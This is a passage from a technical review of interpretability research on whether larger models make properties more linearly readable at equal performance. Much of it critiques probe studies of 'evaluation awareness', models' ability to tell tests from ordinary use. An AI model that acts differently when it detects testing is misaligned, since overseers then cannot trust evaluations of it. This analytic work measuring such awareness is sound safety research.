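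Carmichael attributes the low scores to the combination of 24 layers and 16 heads. Both low-scoring sizes have this combination, and no other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of head count. Learning rate and batch size also change with model size in Pythia.

The pattern could also be partly a coincidence. Carmichael calculates a 1 in 28 chance that two sizes chosen in advance would have the two lowest scores of the eight. But he identified the combination after seeing the scores, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also have the same numbers of layers and heads as each other. If the scores were random, the chance that the two lowest would belong to matching models would therefore be 2 in 28, or about 7 per cent. A fluke is less likely because the model trained without duplicate texts, which came from a separate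 training run, also scored low.

Decision quality is also a narrow property. Carmichael tested his probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On confident but false answers, the AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.568 in three models, so the probes barely detected these falsehoods. A model with a low score for decision quality could still represent truth clearly. Pythia 1.4B looks better on subspace PGA, which measures how activations are arranged.

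Another reason not to generalise from this property is that the signal left after fully controlling for the output should vanish as a model approaches perfect prediction from its activations, whereas truth or grammaticality could remain perfectly legible. If a model made perfect use of the information in its activations, its output probabilities would be correct given that information, and its expected loss on each token would equal their entropy. Everything a probe could learn about the expected loss could then be calculated from the output. So any signal that remains after this control shows that the model has failed to use some of its information.

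Carmichael is an independent researcher and the paper's only author. He has published his code and results, so the measurements are easy to check, but separating the effects of depth and heads would require new training runs.

### Equal loss on artificial text

The clearest evidence for the hypothesis comes from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models to fill in a hidden token on text from three artificial sources. The first was a random grammar with 50 symbols that act like categories such as "noun phrase". The second was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. The third was OPT, a family of language models. Because the researchers knew how each text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss.

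They then trained linear probes on the activations. For the random grammar, the probe had to identify which symbol covered a stretch of up to 32 tokens, an abstract property because no single token determines it. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones had higher probe accuracy, by 6.9 per cent for the grammar, 4.5 per cent for the hidden Markov model and 2.0 per cent for the text from OPT.

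Some of this gain may come from giving the probe more inputs. Liu and colleagues concatenated the activations of all the tokens in a sentence before training the probe. For a 32-token sentence, the probe gets 8,192 inputs from a model of width 256 and 32,768 from one of width 1,024. Probing untrained networks of each size would show how much of the gain comes from width alone. A difference in skill may also contribute, because a larger model with "almost the same loss" may still be slightly closer to the optimum.

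Another of their experiments avoids the problem of width by keeping the architecture fixed at 235 million parameters and changing the training. They added an objective designed to reduce performance on the probing tasks without raising the loss. They also tested a lookup table, an imaginary model whose activations are the correct probabilities for each token.

| Model | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Probe accuracy, 32-token stretch | Probe accuracy, 16-token stretch |
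|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Added objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicts perfectly but has the lowest probe accuracy, so good prediction doesn't require an easily readable representation of the grammar. The comparison between the two trained models shows that legibility can differ even when loss and capacity are the same.

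Liu and colleagues explain the effect of size by the flatness of the loss around the trained weights. If we add random noise with variance σ² to every weight of a model at its minimum loss, the loss rises on average by about

½ × σ² × Tr(H),

where Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian matrix, is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights. They proved that the randomness of training on small batches tends to move a model toward solutions with a smaller trace. A small network can be turned into a larger one with the same output by adding weights of zero or copying existing ones. The larger architecture can therefore reach solutions at least as flat as those of the smaller one, and often flatter.

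Their measurements agree with this. On the random grammar, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, while probe accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent. But some other effect of size could have caused both changes. Liu and colleagues' proof that the flattest solution has the most useful features covers only a small network that learns to match brackets. They also note that training a model on real text to the minimum loss is not yet practical, so ordinary language models may behave differently.

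### More neurons, with or without a better loss

Toy models also show that equal loss can hide large differences in how understandable the neurons are. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained a network with one layer of neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were active at a time. They measured how far each neuron specialises in a single feature:

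r = response to its strongest feature / sum of its responses to all features.

A neuron that responds with strength 3 to one feature and strength 1 to another has an r of 0.75. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as having a single meaning if r was above 0.999.

With 1,024 neurons, changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of single-meaning neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron and five had two. The neurons' biases, the constants added to their inputs, explain much of the difference. Single-meaning neurons had negative biases, which stop them from responding to weak interference from other features. When Jermyn and colleagues gave all the neurons a strongly negative bias before training, training reliably produced networks in which most features had their own neuron.

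Networks with more neurons also had more neurons with a single meaning. A network with slightly more neurons than features could give every feature at least one of its own. This supports the idea that capacity makes it possible for each feature to have its own neuron, but extra neurons may also improve the loss. The comparison at equal loss varied the learning rate, with the number of neurons fixed. Together, the experiments suggest that capacity limits how understandable the neurons can be, and that training determines how close the network gets to that limit.

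When more features are active at once than the input has dimensions, the network has to use more neurons with several meanings, even if it has extra neurons. This is the same problem as interference in a wide model with too many active features.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then exchange information with only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

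To measure understandability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the loss on that task at 0.15, and replaced the activation of each removed part with its average. The score was the average number of nonzero weights in the remaining circuits, and lower was better.

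One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP detects opening quotation marks, whether single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine nonzero weights and 12 nodes, which are neurons and other single entries.

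The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar loss. When Gao and colleagues widened the sparse models without adding layers, the circuits became smaller at a given loss. When they also kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both loss and circuit size fell. These results directly support the hypothesis for this measure and this kind of model.

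However, circuit size somewhat favours sparse, wide models as a measure. Spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons gives each neuron fewer connections, so the circuit can have fewer weights even if the meaning of each neuron is no clearer. Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. They worked through three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each.

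*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses part of this objection by examining single weights. It tested a sparse model from Gao and colleagues' work, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on short stories, and Pythia 70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, unlike those in the ordinary models. So the sparse models' advantage isn't only that they have fewer connections. But the paper compares sparse training with ordinary training, which leaves open whether a larger sparse model has clearer weights than a smaller one.

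The amount of computation sparse training needs limits its use. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also found it hard to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Ordinary training puts no comparable pressure on a model to use extra width to keep concepts apart, so the benefit of width may not carry over to ordinary models.

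### When legibility and performance come apart

Matching two models on task accuracy assumes that accuracy measures how well a model grasps the property. Mistral-7B gives reason to doubt this, because a probe on its activations identified the larger of two numbers more accurately than its answers did. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports similar gaps in six other models, whose answers were right 51 to 70 per cent of the time, while their probes were right at least 93.5 per cent of the time. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B both answered at about chance level because they almost always chose the second number. Their accuracy matches only because neither model used the information in its activations.

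Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent, and adding the probe's loss to the training objective raised it to 94.8 per cent. Two models that perform equally before fine-tuning may therefore perform differently after it, although their capacity hasn't changed. Probes on the first three layers were less accurate than those on later layers, but their accuracy better predicted which models would answer well. This could be because later layers represent the comparison too late for the rest of the network to use it. Reporting results only for the best layer would hide this relationship.

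Legibility and performance are related, however. *Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis, examined whether sudden gains in accuracy as models grow coincide with changes in their activations. It used 37 models from eight families and 27 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The link was a matter of degree and differed between families. The amount of information that probes could read followed the models' accuracy most consistently when accuracy jumped, whether strongly or weakly, and less consistently when it rose smoothly. During strong jumps, the information first became readable at an earlier relative depth, while the layer with the highest probe accuracy moved deeper. If accuracy jumps within the range of model sizes being compared, the trend in legibility will combine the effects of capacity and performance.

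In a much simpler setting, *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) compared task performance with legibility throughout training. The paper trained transformers with about 142,000 parameters on sequences from a three-state hidden Markov model. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and the paper used a linear probe to estimate these probabilities from the final layer. Over 10 million training steps, the prediction loss and the probe's error fell together in all 16 networks, both roughly as power laws.

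Farrugia-Roberts continued one run for 100 million steps. At about 50 million, the probe's error stopped falling and began to rise, before apparently levelling off. He suggests that a network of limited size can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly and settles on a slightly different solution. If α is the representation that the network approaches, γ its current representation and α + δ the ideal one, then

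squared error = |γ − α|² − 2(γ − α)·δ + |δ|².

Suppose the ideal representation is a single number, 1, but the network's value moves from 3 toward 0.5. Its squared error falls from 4 to 0 as it reaches 1, then rises toward 0.25. A researcher who probed the network when the value was 1 would find a perfect representation, although the value was still moving toward 0.5.

Capacity could therefore also matter because a larger network might settle closer to the ideal. Farrugia-Roberts varied only the amount of training, so his experiment doesn't test this. His explanation of the reversal is also only illustrative, because a simple version of the formula did not fit the measured errors.

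### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

More capacity does not always make a property more legible at equal performance. For decision quality, Pythia 1.4B had less than half the smaller model's score at a perplexity of about 25. Performance alone does not determine legibility either. Liu and colleagues changed probe accuracy by about seven points while keeping the architecture the same and the loss almost the same, and Jermyn and colleagues changed the number of single-meaning neurons just by changing the learning rate.

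The best-supported hypothesis is that extra capacity makes more legible solutions possible, while training determines whether the network learns them. This fits the results from the toy models and the sparse transformers, and it is consistent with Pythia 1.4B, where a signal that was strong early in training later faded. It doesn't predict that a larger ordinary model will be more legible than a smaller one.

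It is still unclear whether capacity helps on average in ordinary language models, especially for properties such as truth or grammaticality. Li and Kim's results for grammar hint at such an effect, but they did not compare models at equal performance. A direct test would require training models of several widths on the same text, with the same number of layers and heads, and saving checkpoints often enough to compare the models at equal loss. It would also require repeating each run and applying the same probes to untrained networks of every width.

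The number of runs needed to detect a difference between two model sizes depends on how much scores vary between runs. Over the last four measurements of Pythia 1B, the score for decision quality had a standard deviation of about 0.023. If separate runs vary by the same amount, detecting a difference of 0.03 with 80 per cent probability would take about ten runs of each size.

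## Comparing models from different families

Few researchers can afford to train ten models of each size, so most compare models that developers have already released. They often pool several families to cover a wide range of sizes, but these models differ in much more than size. Lugoloobi and Russell included several families in their study of problem difficulty because earlier work had shown that models of similar size can behave differently if their architecture or training differs.

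Conclusions about how size affects evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, can depend on whether a study pools model families. One study pooled four families and reported that evaluation awareness grows with size according to a power law. Another measured more sizes within each family and found no trend common to all of them.

### What changes along with size

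Model families are trained on different amounts and kinds of text. Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Qwen 2.5 models on up to 18 trillion, 60 times as many. A family trained on more exam questions, or more discussion of AI testing, may represent "this is a test" more clearly at every size.

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can change what a probe has to predict. If one tokeniser keeps "Tokyo" whole and another splits it into "Tok" and "yo", the model using the second tokeniser makes an extra, easy prediction. Any score calculated token by token, such as Carmichael's for decision quality, then covers a different mixture of easy and hard cases for each model.

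Models with the same parameter count can also differ in depth and width. Qwen 2.5 3B has 36 layers of width 2,048, and Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers of width 3,072. Llama's wider activations should have less interference between features, but Qwen has more layers for researchers to choose from.

Some developers use distillation, training a small model to match a larger model's probabilities for the next token. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone, so a distilled model may represent distinctions that a model of the same size trained without distillation would not. Google used distillation for Gemma 2 2B and 9B but not for 27B, and this difference could flatten or reverse a size trend in that family.

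Post-training, which includes teaching a model to follow instructions, can raise or lower a probe score. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nilesh Nayan and colleagues report probe scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of 11 models. Instruction tuning lowered the AUROC for evaluation awareness in seven of the 11, and the changes ranged from −0.081 to +0.123.

Instruction-tuned models also use a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Small changes to the text around a prompt can affect the results. When Nayan and colleagues added a few sentences to each test prompt, such as a statement that the assistant was undergoing testing, the AUROC of individual Gemma models changed by between −0.084 and +0.137. The average change was close to zero, so an average over many models would hide this sensitivity.

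Parameter count is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model because each token passes through only some of the MLPs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has about 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for any one token. Counting all the parameters instead of only those used per token makes the model almost six times larger in a size comparison.

### The power law for evaluation awareness

The power law comes from *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, in which Chaudhary and colleagues applied an existing probing method to more models. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had introduced the method using only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The method builds a difference-of-means probe at each layer from 203 pairs of artificial prompts. In each pair, one prompt suggests a test and the other suggests ordinary use.

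Chaudhary and colleagues then tested each direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of which represent tests. A prompt's score is the average projection of its tokens' activations onto the direction. For each model, they kept the layer with the AUROC farthest from 0.5. A power law for this distance has the form

|AUROC − 0.5| = a × N^b,

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants. The paper shows a smoothed trend line, but gives no values for the constants and no measure of fit. The law also can't hold indefinitely, because the distance can't exceed 0.5.

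The number of models is unclear too. The paper reports 15 models from four families, but its methods section lists only ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Llama 3.1, two of Phi-3 and one of GPT-OSS. Five Qwen 2.5 models would bring the total to 15, but Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of the main analysis and don't say how many Qwen models they tested.

If the trend is based on the ten named models, half its points come from Gemma 3, and only Llama 3.1 70B has more than 27 billion parameters. That model is closely related to the one used to develop the recipe, so the recipe may suit it unusually well. GPT-OSS has only one point, so we can't measure a trend within that family. Llama and Phi-3 have two points each, which is enough to see a rise or fall but not to tell whether it follows a power law.

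Using the distance from 0.5 also hides the direction of a probe's errors. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.30 in a small model and 0.80 in a large one. The distances are 0.20 and 0.30, which looks like a moderate increase in the same ability. But the small model's probe usually ranks ordinary prompts as more test-like than real tests. That model's activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the direction learned from the artificial pairs has the wrong sign on SAD, and correcting it requires the SAD labels. Choosing the best layer on SAD adds the inflation described earlier for deep models.

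The exclusion of Qwen matters most. Chaudhary and colleagues justify this by citing unusual patterns across Qwen's layers and reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data during training. Their appendix also shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with size. A forum post about the project, *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, had named Qwen and LLaMA as the families the project would study. Leaving out one of them after it failed to show the expected trend makes the trend in the remaining families look more general than it is.

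The rule was also applied unevenly. The best layer was layer 2 in Qwen 2.5 32B and layer 3 in Gemma 3 27B. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that these two anomalies may have a common cause, but they kept Gemma 3 27B.

GPT-OSS-20B was also tested with three chat templates, and the developer's default gave a substantially higher peak than the other two. Using each developer's own template is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't make the templates equivalent. GPT-OSS has only one point in the comparison, and that point would have been much lower with another template, even with the same weights.

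### More sizes within each family

Archit Manek applied nearly the same method to 11 models in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. He also asked each model directly whether a SAD prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy of the model's answers |
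|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
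| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

Comparing only two model sizes can be misleading. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six Qwen models, the larger model scores higher in seven and lower in eight. The score rises by 0.043 from the 0.5B model to the 14B model but falls by 0.102 from the 3B model to the 7B model.

Many of these differences could be noise. With 200 test items in each class, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.025. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between their AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.035. Only four of the 15 differences are more than twice that standard error, and two of those are rises and two are falls.

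In Gemma 2, the AUROC falls with each increase in model size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586. The models' own accuracy falls too. Google trained only the largest of the three without distillation, so the two larger models differ in training method as well as size.

To check whether the models had memorised the test, Manek gave them the first 60 per cent of each of 50 SAD questions and measured how closely their continuations matched the rest. The overlap was low for every model, between 0.114 and 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was not unusual for Qwen. All 11 models also predicted SAD text less accurately than comparable text from the same benchmark. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain Qwen's irregular scores, though Qwen may still have been trained on more text about AI testing in general.

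Manek's results refute the claim that a power law holds in every model family. They don't directly test the trend in the families that Chaudhary and colleagues fitted, because the two analyses share no models. Manek's main families are Qwen 2.5, which Chaudhary and colleagues excluded from their fit, and Gemma 2, whereas they used Gemma 3. His two Llama models come from the 3.2 release, and theirs come from 3.1.

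Nayan and colleagues used the same procedure on both generations of Gemma. They also tested the probes on Devbunova's prompts, which separate the purpose of a prompt from its format.

| Model | SAD, base | SAD, instruction-tuned | Devbunova's prompts, base | Devbunova's prompts, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.675 | 0.687 | 0.680 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.712 | 0.718 |
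| Gemma 3 1B | 0.761 | 0.680 | 0.697 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.673 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.696 | 0.810 | 0.665 | 0.728 |

In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, SAD scores rise with model size from 0.680 to 0.810, which supports Chaudhary and colleagues' finding. But the base models show no such rise, and neither do the tuned models on Devbunova's prompts. The trend may therefore depend on how larger tuned models represent the format of SAD's questions.

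From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, Manek's score falls by 0.096, while Nayan and colleagues' scores rise for both the base and tuned versions. For the tuned Llama 3.2 models, however, the two studies' scores differ by at most 0.013. So the method can give consistent results, but some difference in the details, such as the prompt layout or the choice of model version, reversed the Gemma trend.

Across all 36 probe results that Nayan and colleagues list, for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of size is about −0.05. When they asked the models themselves to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use, they found a weak trend, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, about as much as a tenfold increase in size or more.

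These probe scores are also weak evidence of how much information the activations contain. In the tuned Gemma 2 9B, the standard recipe reached an AUROC of 0.707 on SAD, while a logistic-regression probe trained on other SAD prompts reached 0.996. The lower score therefore measures how well a direction from 203 artificial pairs transfers to SAD, and a model family could score poorly because those pairs suit it badly.

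The higher number doesn't prove evaluation awareness either. One of SAD's ordinary prompts is "Could you write me a lecture about Critical Path Method (CPM)?", which looks nothing like an exam question. A probe can learn that difference in format, as Devbunova's first probe did. She tested only one model, so her results can't show whether this reliance on format grows with model size.

### Why the best layer moves

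Manek emphasizes where the signal is strongest more than how strong it is. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer is near the end of the 1.5B and 3B models, in the middle of the 7B model and near the start of the two largest. In Gemma 2, the best layer also shifts from late to earlier, but only at 27B. In Llama 3.2, it is in the middle at both sizes.

Manek suggests that small models rely on local cues that become linearly separable only after much processing, while large models represent the whole prompt's context early. He is cautious about this explanation because a late peak could also mean that the information was present earlier in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

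The position of the earliest peak suggests a simpler explanation. Manek reads activations as they enter a layer and numbers the layers from 1. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1. By these definitions, the best probe reads the token vectors before any attention, when each vector depends only on its own token. Averaging them over the prompt produces a weighted word count, which shuffling the words would not change.

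Such a probe can detect a prompt's purpose only through its vocabulary. In the 32B model, the best probe comes after just one layer, or two if the numbering starts from zero. The early peaks suggest that the direction transfers best when it tracks surface form, but this doesn't explain why the same word counts are less useful in the small models.

The best layer can also jump because two layers have nearly equal scores. Nayan and colleagues tested Qwen3 with its "thinking" mode on and off. Both modes use the same weights and differ only in the layout around the prompt.

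| Qwen3 model | AUROC, thinking off | AUROC, thinking on | Relative depth of best layer, off | Relative depth of best layer, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.718 | 0.734 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1.7B | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 4B | 0.748 | 0.729 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 8B | 0.727 | 0.778 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 14B | 0.684 | 0.696 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

With thinking on, the best layer is early in every model above 0.6B, as Manek's account would predict for large models. With thinking off, the best layer gets later as model size increases from 4B to 14B. Turning thinking on in the 14B model moves the best layer from layer 33 to layer 6 but changes the AUROC by only 0.012. A shift in the best layer is therefore weak evidence that larger models process the property differently, unless the whole curve of scores across layers also shifts.

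Manek builds a "test" direction by subtracting the average for ordinary use from the average for tests, but he counts ordinary use as the positive class. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore means that ordinary prompts lie farther along the direction than tests do. He warns against interpreting whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5, because he builds the direction from the token that holds the answer but evaluates it on the average over the prompt.

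The sign still affects which layer counts as the peak. A layer with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the classes as well as one with 0.8. It could be the peak under Chaudhary and colleagues' measure, but not if a researcher takes the highest AUROC. Many layers probably fall below 0.5. In Nayan and colleagues' results for the tuned Gemma 3 4B, for instance, the best layer scored 0.755, but the average over all layers was 0.465. Publishing the AUROC of every layer, with its sign, would show whether the two methods produce conflicting evidence about the models or differ only in which peaks they count.

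### Qwen and Llama at 3 billion parameters

Comparing models of the same size from two families can show how much legibility depends on factors other than size. In Carmichael's measurements of decision quality, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.263 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.091. He trained seven probes on each model, starting each probe from different weights. The Qwen scores ranged from 0.225 to 0.288 and the Llama scores from 0.084 to 0.102, so the lowest Qwen score was more than twice the highest Llama score.

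Llama's activation is 1.5 times as wide as the other model's, so width alone would predict a higher score for Llama. Too little probe training is also unlikely to explain the gap, because Carmichael used the same number of examples per dimension for both models, and Llama's score stayed low with larger training sets. A probe with a hidden layer reached only 0.102 on Llama's test data.

The gap between the families differs by model size. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.286, slightly more than Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 0.275, but Qwen was far ahead among the 3B models, so a study of only one size class would have been misleading. Llama's 3B model has more layers than its 1B model (28 compared with 16) and a greater width (3,072 compared with 2,048), but fewer attention heads (24 compared with 32). Carmichael notes that distillation also differs between these models.

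He also compared two models with the same shape. Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, yet they scored 0.313 and 0.093. Their parameter counts differ mainly because Llama's vocabulary has about 95,000 more tokens. Each token needs one vector at the input and another in the output matrix, so the extra vocabulary adds

95,000 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 0.8 billion parameters.

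Almost all of Llama's additional size therefore lies outside the layers that compute the activations. The number of layers, the number of heads and the width can't explain the difference in scores, so the possible causes include training data, tokeniser and training method.

These comparisons show that size doesn't determine legibility across families, but each compares only two finished models. Using seven probes per model measures uncertainty in the probing, not variation between training runs. The gap of 0.172 at 3B is much larger than the late fluctuations in Pythia 1B's score, although Pythia 1.4B's score halved late in training. Without other checkpoints of Llama 3.2 3B, we can't tell whether it would also have scored well earlier in training.

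### GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

The problem is worse when researchers compare only two models that differ in both family and size. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a 2026 forum study, compared GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with Gemma 2 9B, which is about 73 times as large. The author describes the study as a small-scale exploration and expresses moderate confidence in the method.

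The study used 688 short texts that expressed the same ideas in different forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". A sparse autoencoder turned each text's activations into a list of features. The study then looked for specialist features, which respond mainly to one combination of topic and form.

In both models, specialists mostly tracked form. The average overlap in specialists between two forms of a topic was 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma, where 1 means that the two forms share all their specialists. The full lists of features tracked topic better. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.503 for texts on the same topic and 0.137 for texts on different topics. In Gemma, the averages were 0.825 and 0.695.

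The gap shrinks from 0.366 in GPT-2 to 0.130 in Gemma, the larger model, but this may not mean that topic separates texts less clearly in Gemma. A text activated about 1 per cent of the features in GPT-2's autoencoder and between 7 and 38 per cent in Gemma's. If two unrelated texts each activate a random share p of the features, all at equal strength, their expected cosine is about p. That is about 0.01 for GPT-2 and up to 0.38 for Gemma, even if the features carry no information about topic.

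The study notes that density compresses the gap and uses other measures to argue that topics are better organised in Gemma. One is the share of variance in the first two principal components, which was 12.8 per cent in GPT-2 and 52.5 per cent in Gemma. But principal components are calculated without the topic labels, so a high share shows only that a few directions account for much of the variance. Another measure compares how tightly texts cluster by topic and by form. Topic scored higher by 0.042 in GPT-2 and 0.080 in Gemma, but this measure also depends on distances between lists of very different density.

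The study also found that texts clustered by topic in all four sampled layers of GPT-2 but only in the last of the four in Gemma. The sampled layers all came from the second half of each model. Each layer had its own autoencoder, so differences between layers could come from the autoencoders as well as from the model.

In both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B, individual specialists follow form and the overall pattern follows topic. This similarity is more convincing because the models differ in size, data, training method and autoencoder. But any difference between their results could come from any of those factors. Gemma 2 2B would be a better comparison for Gemma 2 9B than GPT-2 is, because Google has released autoencoders for both in one collection, Gemma Scope.

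### Ways to make comparisons fairer

Controlled suites such as Pythia remove the most differences between models, because all sizes share the same training text and tokeniser, though learning rate and shape still vary. Results from Pythia may not apply to other families, because the combination of layers and heads that scored poorly in Pythia isn't the one that scored poorly in Llama. Pythia models also aren't instruction-tuned, so they are less useful for studying how chat models recognise tests.

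When researchers do pool families, they can add family terms to a regression:

score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + one constant for each family.

The family constants absorb any advantage that a family has at every size, so only differences within families determine b. For Manek's 11 models, b is about −0.05, so AUROC falls by about 0.05 for every tenfold increase in size. Without the family constants, b is about −0.07.

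But this regression assumes that all families have the same slope. When each family is fitted separately, the slope is about −0.01 for Qwen 2.5 and −0.15 for Gemma 2, so the common value describes neither family. Letting each family have its own slope fixes this but requires models of several sizes in each family. A family with only one model doesn't affect the estimate of b, because its constant fits that model exactly.

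Carmichael used a regression of this kind for decision quality and found that family accounted for more of the variation than size did. He also removed the size trend and shuffled the family labels 50,000 times. In about 5.3 per cent of the shuffles, the families differed at least as much as they did with their real labels. He treats the shuffling test as a supplementary check because four of the families contributed only one model each.

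Comparing models by capability instead of size would help if capability explains legibility better than parameter count does. Loss per token is a poor measure of capability across families because their tokenisers differ. If one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4, their total losses are 500 and 480. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Dividing total loss by the number of bytes gives a measure that can be compared across models.

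Models that match on one measure of capability can still have very different probe scores. In Manek's results, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 27B were almost equally accurate at recognising tests, at 50.8 and 50.7 per cent, but their probes scored 0.873 and 0.586. However, both accuracies are close to chance, and Llama gave a usable answer to only 60 per cent of the prompts, so the two models may have failed in different ways.

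Comparing layers by relative depth can also mislead, because layers at the same relative depth may do different processing. If recognising a phrase always takes three layers, the result appears at a relative depth of 0.19 in a 16-layer model and 0.05 in a 64-layer one. The result would seem to appear earlier in larger models even though the computation is the same. Plotting scores against both layer number and relative depth would reveal the error.

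Reporting every family takes little effort and can change the conclusion. Of the families in the power-law fit, only Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 have more than one named size. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each family, all three would rise by chance one time in eight. Adding Qwen as a family without a rise weakens the evidence, because at least three of four families would rise by chance five times in 16.

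Researchers could also repeat each measurement with another reasonable chat template. In Qwen3, changing the layout moved the AUROC by up to 0.051 with the same weights. A difference of that size between two models, whether or not they belong to the same family, could therefore come from the template rather than from capacity.
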